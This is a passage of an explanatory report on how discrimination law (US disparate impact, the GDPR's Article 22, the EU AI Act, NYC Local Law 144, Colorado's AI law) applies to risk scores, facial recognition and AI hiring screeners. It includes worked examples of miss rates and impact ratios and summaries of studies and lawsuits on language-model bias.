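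2. **Answer with necessity.** The landlord shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. His records show that tenants with low scores miss rent payments more often.
3. **Offer a less harmful alternative.** The applicants show that another practice would serve the same purpose. A rule based only on past rent payments predicts missed rent equally well, and it rejects 280 of the Black applicants and 220 of the White ones.

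The landlord could lose at the third step even though his software works. A landlord who has compared a product with a simple rule, as researchers did with COMPAS, already has much of the evidence this step requires.

Disparate impact law gives an advantage to owners who never measure errors by group, because those who do may have to hand the results to someone who is suing them. The Bridges ruling removes that advantage for British public bodies, because failing to check is itself a breach.

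### The US government's retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) adds that the administration will review pending lawsuits and court settlements that rely on disparate impact theory.

The agencies followed. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination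 Cases*. The commission could probably still bring much of its case against Rite Aid, because that case also concerned untested software and poor pictures.

The change to Title VI matters most for police and courts, many of which receive federal money. A defendant who challenges a risk score under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection has to prove intentional discrimination, and a gap in false positive rates does not prove intent. The Title VI rules did not require proof of intent, but since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, only the government has been able to enforce their disparate impact provisions. Now that the Justice Department has removed those provisions from its rules, federal law offers little remedy for the unequal error rates that ProPublica found in Broward County.

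The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further on employment, declaring in a June 9 opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal results alone and so push them to make decisions based on race.

Knappenberger reports how the office would change each step. The person suing would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, not an outside factor. The employer would need to show only that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Any alternative would have to be equally effective and less harmful.

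Under that reading, almost any software that predicts better than chance would pass the second step, so the dispute would mostly be about causes and alternatives. Tests that isolate the cause of a gap, such as paired-ad audits, would then matter more.

The office has some reason to worry about decisions by race, because an owner who closes a gap by setting a different threshold for each race risks a claim of disparate treatment. But the traditional steps do not require equal results. A well-justified practice is allowed unless a less harmful one would serve the same purpose. The owner can often look for a better input or a simpler formula instead, and apply it to everyone.

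### What private parties and states can still do

The opinion binds only the commission that asked for it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It is not a court ruling and changes no statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and claims under state law survive. In October the commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the withdrawal as close. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the 1991 law either.

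People can therefore still sue over jobs and housing, though they have to pay for lawyers and statistics that a federal agency might once have supplied. Their ability to sue over credit is less certain. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three long-standing protections in its lending rules.

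States have their own discrimination laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Their position could still face a challenge, because the president's order told the U.S. attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

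Of the three kinds of system, these remaining claims fit ad delivery best. The Equal Rights Center's case over college ads relies on the District of Columbia's own laws, so it does not need a federal agency's support. The Justice Department's case over Meta's housing ads did need that support, and the current department would be unlikely to bring the disparate impact part of that case.

People wrongly arrested after a face search usually have a different claim. Alain Vizcay Osorio can sue the Kentucky detective because the police allegedly had no adequate grounds to arrest him. It helps him that he does not have to prove that the software makes more mistakes for one group than another, but that question may therefore never be settled in his case.

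The US retreat from disparate impact does not change legal duties in Europe. The Dutch and French rulings against Meta relied on laws against indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) made it much harder for companies to avoid this rule by selling scores and leaving the decisions to their customers.

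The woman in the case, known as OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if its customer, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

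The rule bans automated decisions, with exceptions, and applies even if nobody complains. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

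Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, emphasizes that the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Override rates are therefore legal evidence of how strongly a customer relies on a score, as well as a measure of how reviewers behave. If a bank's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score looks like the decision. Kentucky's judges mostly set the recommendations aside, so those recommendations would look much less like decisions.

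Adding a human reviewer can take a system outside Article 22 without making it fairer, as those judges' uneven overrides show. Article 22 would not have helped Loomis even in Europe, because his judge gave reasons for the sentence besides the risk score, and because a separate EU directive, with a similar rule on automated decisions, covers police and criminal courts.

Ad delivery is fully automatic, but missing one job ad may not affect a person significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle that question.

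Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people and let them ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

### Predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police could not, for example, watch a man because software had rated him dangerous based on his age, address and debts.

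The ban does not apply to software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

A tool like COMPAS would probably fall outside the ban if it relied on a verified criminal record as well as a profile. The Act lists tools that predict reoffending on more than profiling alone as high-risk, so they are legal but subject to extra duties. The boundary is uncertain because COMPAS also uses information about friends, work and education. A simple points system with weights set by hand might not count as AI. The ban would not address unequal error rates in tools it doesn't cover.

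### Live facial recognition in public

The AI Act also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

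Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police can start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours.

British practice is much looser. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. An EU police force might get approval to look for the rape suspects, but routine checks on registered offenders would probably not fit any exception.

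The EU ban would not have prevented the arrest of Robert Williams, because police searched for his face long after the theft and the ban doesn't cover such searches. It also doesn't apply to shops. Those cases fall under other laws and, eventually, the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules are the part of the AI Act closest to the tests in this report. Developers will have to check their data for bias, measure accuracy, design the system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, tell buyers how it performs for particular groups. Users will have to monitor the system and keep its logs. The rules cover tools that predict reoffending, software that targets job ads, and most face identification systems.

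These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Less than a week earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses just mentioned, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

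The duties would work better against some failures than others. A developer that checked its software for bias and reported the results by group would have had to disclose a gap like the one in the old British search software. For face identification, the Act will generally require two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That might stop some bad matches, but two people comparing the same dim still with the same license photo could both have picked Williams, and neither would have had to find out where he was on the day of the theft.

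Systems already on the market when the rules begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. An EU agency that buys software in 2026 could therefore use it for years before the duties apply. The agency can avoid the wait by writing these duties into the contract, including error rates by group, access to the logs and the right to run its own tests.

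## Applying the tests to AI that screens job applicants

An employer with 2,000 applications for the same kind of job may have a language model read them first. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. The employer's software sends the model a job posting, one application and a written instruction (the prompt), such as "rate this applicant from 0 to 100." The software then sorts the applications by score, and a recruiter reads the highest-scoring ones. In other versions, the model answers only yes or no, or summarizes each résumé for the recruiter.

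There are few good figures on how many employers use AI to screen applicants. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an estimate that about one in four organizations use AI or automation in hiring, a category that includes much simpler software. The share is probably higher among the largest companies. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often automates some of the sorting.

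### What the score predicts

Unlike COMPAS, a general-purpose language model was not built to predict a particular outcome. Its score is a plausible answer to the prompt, and unless the employer checks, nobody knows whether high-scoring applicants do the job better than low-scoring ones.

Some vendors instead train a model on past hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares one company's model of this kind with several general language models on accuracy and bias. The company's own researchers ran the comparison, so they had an interest in the result, but an employer could ask for the same test on its own applicants. A model trained on hiring data does have a target, but if that target is whom recruiters chose, it is only a proxy outcome for who could do the job.

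### A worked example

Suppose the 2,000 applicants belong to two groups of equal size, and the employer later works out who was qualified. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 200 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 15% |
| Qualified applicants | 250 | 250 |
| Qualified and selected | 160 | 110 |
| Qualified but rejected (miss rate) | 36% | 56% |
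| Selected but not qualified | 40 | 40 |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 15 / 20, or 0.75. Under the US four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb" and has proposed to withdraw the hiring guidelines that contain it.

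The gap of five percentage points is about 2.9 standard errors by the formula used for paired ads. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in 1,000. If each group had only 100 applicants and the model selected 20 from one and 15 from the other, the impact ratio would still be 0.75. But the gap would be only 0.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large more than a third of the time. The rule can also miss gaps that are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model selected 2,000 of 10,000 people in one group and 1,700 of 10,000 in the other, the ratio would be 0.85, which is above the guideline, but the gap would be more than five standard errors.

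The impact ratio also does not depend on who was qualified. In the table, the model rejected 36 percent of the qualified people in Group A and 56 percent in Group B. If only 172 people in Group B had been qualified and the model had selected the same 110 of them, the miss rate would have been 36 percent in both groups, but the impact ratio would still have been 0.75. An employer could raise the ratio to 0.8 and satisfy the guideline by selecting ten more unqualified people from Group B, while still rejecting the same 140 qualified people.

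### Deciding who was qualified

The employer could get the figure of 250 by asking experienced recruiters to read the applications without seeing the scores, but the recruiters may have biases of their own. It could also use performance reviews, but these exist only for the people it hired, just as courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release.

Suppose 300 people in Group B could do the job, but the recruiters overlook 50 who learned the trade without a degree. If the model also rejects those 50, its real miss rate is 190 of 300, or 63 percent. The employer's test gives 140 of 250, or 56 percent, because it counts only the people the recruiters judged qualified and so leaves out the 50 that both the recruiters and the model missed.

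A better check would be for the employer to give a short task that resembles the job to a random sample of applicants, including rejected ones. The result would still be a proxy for job performance, but it wouldn't depend on how anybody reads a résumé.

### Review and correction

A qualified applicant whom the model rejects loses a chance at a job, so the miss rate is the main measure to compare. The conflict between fairness measures that divided ProPublica and Northpointe will often arise in a real applicant pool, but it does not arise in this example because the two groups have equal base rates.

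Human review does little for the people the model misses, because the recruiter reads only the 350 selected applications. Nobody opens the 1,650 rejected ones, which include 230 from qualified people. The employer could mix a random tenth of the rejected applications in with the selected ones, without telling the recruiter which are which. The recruiter would then find about 23 qualified people among the rejected applicants, roughly 9 from Group A and 14 from Group B. Those numbers are too small to measure the gap between the groups, so the employer would have to combine several rounds of hiring.

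Suppose the sample shows that the model marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common in Group B and irrelevant to this job. The employer rewrites the prompt and tests it on new applicants. If the model now selects 200 people from Group A, of whom 160 are qualified, and 190 from Group B, of whom 150 are qualified, the miss rates are 36 and 40 percent, and Group B has gained without a loss to Group A. Selecting 150 people from each group would have produced a perfect impact ratio without helping applicants in either group.

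### Experiments that change only the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending them invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. The largest recent experiment, by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Applications with distinctively White names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

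In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both people in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone screen. The table gives results for six of the models, in percentage points.

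| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favor of White names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favor of Black names | Not significant |
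| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

The only model from 2023 favored White names, by slightly more than human employers had. None of the 13 later models did, and nine of them favored Black names, though two of those nine results, including Gemini's, were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which they didn't test, that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models toward neutrality.

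In a paired test, only the pairs with different answers count. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. If names had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal. The difference of 510, divided by the total of 24,024 pairs, gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

The average gap can be small even when many individual decisions change. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favor of Black names, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent. Most of these differences canceled out in the average. Some may reflect instability or things other than race that a name suggests, but an applicant who misses a phone screen because of her first name still has a complaint.

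How much a gap matters also depends on the share of applicants the model selects. A gap of three percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.95 if the model selects 60 percent of one group and 57 percent of the other, but 0.67 if it selects 9 percent and 6 percent.

Employers have good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to their own systems. The prompt included the job's title, company, place and date, but no description of the work. Several of the models are small, cheap versions, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newest OpenAI models. Most importantly, identical résumés can't show whether a model penalizes things that are more common in one group, such as the employment gaps in the example, so a model could pass this test perfectly and still have an impact ratio of 0.75.

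### Other signs of an unexpected direction

Several other studies have found that models favor women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models in a Japanese setting, summarizes earlier work. In one study of 22 models and 70 professions, nearly all the models favored women. In another, which used real anonymized résumés, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The direction of the bias may depend on how the prompt frames the task and on gendered wording in the job description.

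A model's preference at one step can also reverse at the next. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models were more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but recommended lower pay for the women. An employer that used a model for both decisions and tested only hiring would conclude that women had the advantage.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A version of Claude scored a well-qualified résumé higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A test that compared only men with women would have missed both effects. They matter if some applications in the pool have names and others don't, for instance because the employer removes names in one office but not in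 another.

Together, these results give little support to the common assumption that a language model will simply repeat old prejudices against women and Black applicants, and they don't support the assumption that newer models are neutral.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers that screen applicants with AI to commission a "bias audit" of the tool every year, post a summary online and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must cover disparate impact. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, but no result makes a tool illegal under this law.

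Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Part of the reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that many companies say their recruiters are too involved for the rules to apply. The employer in the invented example might say the same, although its recruiter never opens 1,650 of the applications.

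The published audits are also less informative than they seem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but missing data was a larger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 people in one group and 180 of 1,000 in another, for a ratio of 0.9, and the employer doesn't know the race of 500 more applicants. If all 500 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 180 of 1,500, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. On that extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios for which such a calculation was possible could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

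Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real cases, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. The law also lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to contain results from the same analyses.

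Another weakness of the measure for tools that give scores is that auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, while employers usually interview far fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each group score above the median, but 80 of the top 100 belong to one group and 20 to the other. The official impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 100, the actual ratio is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144*, before the law took effect, that this measure could not reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which later carried out many of the audits.

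The city has done little to enforce the law. According to DLA Piper, the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. City officials had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff tested the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department.

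Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But stricter enforcement would mostly produce more audits of the same kind unless the city also changes what an audit has to measure. New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a separate study of how these tools affect employees.

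### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US court case is against a software vendor, not an employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

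In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Gao and colleagues describe them as class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it. The judge called that argument "odd" because it could instead expose the company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

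The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. A hundred rejections are weak evidence of bias on their own, because a hundred recruiters might also have rejected the same résumé. The applicants will need selection rates by group for people with similar qualifications, and Workday and its customers hold that data. If the applicants win, vendors will have a strong reason to run the tests that New York's law doesn't require.

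### The suit over Meta's layoffs

The same problems can arise when an employer scores its current employees. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued over the company's plan to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. According to Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, the employees allege that Meta chose whom to lay off partly by using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and activity, and figures on how much each employee used AI tools. The 26 employees had all taken protected leave, and they say Meta made no allowance for it. Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

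If the allegation is true, this is a clear example of a proxy outcome. Suppose two people each produce 100 units of measured work a month, and one of them takes three months of parental leave. Over a year, her total is 900 and her colleague's is 1,200, so a ranking by totals puts her 25 percent behind, although they work at the same rate. Dividing each total by the months worked would remove the difference, and a test comparing people who had taken leave with those who hadn't would have revealed it before anyone lost a job.

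*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. At an earlier hearing, he had said he would look more closely at four employees on work visas, who might suffer harm that money could not repair (*Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*, Law360). No court has ruled on what part AI played. Meta's defense makes the human role the central factual dispute, so how often people overrode any AI recommendations would be useful evidence, as with SCHUFA's credit scores.

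### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027, the same day as new California rules on automated decisions. It is narrower than the old law but will still impose real duties, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

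According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. Similar duties in hiring would help an applicant if software misread the employment dates on their résumé. They would not help the 140 qualified people in Group B whose data were correct, because no single file shows that the model rejects one group more often.

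The state's rules are still in draft. The version published in October includes requirements for meaningful human review. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise doesn't bind him, and wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Businesses do need some notice to redesign their review processes, but an unequal miss rate is rarely intentional, so the attorney general's approach could leave the most common problem unaddressed for some time.

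### Where the three precedents stop helping

Most of the methods for testing a hiring model come from work on facial recognition, risk scores and ad delivery. The employer still needs an outcome to check the model against, error rates by group at the cutoff it uses, paired tests and a check on its reviewers. But test results for language models go out of date sooner and apply less widely than results for the older systems.

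AI that screens job applicants changes more often than Northpointe's formula, which stayed the same long enough for researchers to argue about it for years. OpenAI's models went from favoring White names by 2.12 points in 2023 to favoring Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and had no detectable gap by 2026. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between annual audits, because the reports gave no version number. A contract should require the vendor to announce each new version in time for the employer to repeat its tests.

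A model's answers also vary with the prompt, so two employers who buy the same model but word their instructions differently can end up with different screening systems. The vendor's test covers an employer's system only if it used that employer's prompt. An employer can measure the effect of wording by running 200 old applications through five reasonable versions of the prompt and counting how many applicants pass the cutoff under some versions but not others. If the model compares several applicants at once, the employer should also shuffle their order. Many models also include some randomness, so the same application may get two different scores on the same day. Gao and colleagues turned this randomness off, but an employer may not have.

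A language model can give a fluent explanation for its score, which COMPAS could not, but the reason it gives may not be the real one. If the model rejects an applicant and writes "lacks management experience," that sentence is generated text, not a record of how the model arrived at the score. The employer can test the reason by adding two years of management experience to the résumé and running it again. If the score doesn't change, the explanation was wrong. The employer can then restore the original résumé and change only the name to see whether that affects the score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses name changes to examine model-written résumé summaries, with 320 first names from eight combinations of race and gender. Summaries need a separate test because a recruiter who reads only the summary can't see what the model left out.

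The last difference is that many employers may use the same model. Suppose ten employers each select 20 percent of their applicants. If their recruiters decided independently, a person who applied to all ten would have an 11 percent chance of ten rejections (0.8 to the tenth power). If all ten used the same model with the same prompt for similar jobs, the chance would be 80 percent, because anyone rejected by one employer would be rejected by all. Each employer would still select 20 percent, so no employer's own audit would show any change. The real figure lies between the two, since recruiters often agree about a résumé and employers use different prompts and cutoffs. A vendor could measure the real figure by running one set of applications through many customers' settings and counting the applicants rejected under all of them.

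### Is a recruiter any easier to test?

Defenders of these tools can reply that recruiters have all the same problems, and that a model is much easier to examine. Recruiters also change their minds, respond to how a question is worded, give reasons that aren't the real ones and share the same prejudices. Kline and colleagues had to send about 83,000 applications to measure bias in human hiring, while Gao and colleagues got more than 670,000 decisions from their 14 models in the race test alone. Researchers can also submit the same résumé under different names to a model that handles each application separately, whereas a recruiter would probably notice the repetition.

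This is a strong argument, and it also applies to correcting bias. An employer that rewrites an AI screener's prompt can rerun old applications the same afternoon and see which applicants do better or worse. If it instead gave its recruiters a training course on bias, it would have to wait months to learn whether they had changed.

But the argument supports only tested models, and New York's experience suggests that many employers won't test properly even when the law requires it. A name test also covers only what the tester thought to change. It can show that a model treats applicants named Emily and Lakisha alike, but not how it treats people with employment gaps, foreign degrees or a disability that shows in their work history.

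A fair test compares the model with the recruiters it would replace, using the same applications. The employer could have both select a fifth of 500 old applications, use a work-sample task to identify the qualified applicants, and compare the share of them that the model and the recruiters missed in each group. If the recruiters missed 60 percent of the qualified people in Group B and the model missed 56 percent, the model would be a small improvement, but the employer would still have good reason to find out why it rejected more than half of them.
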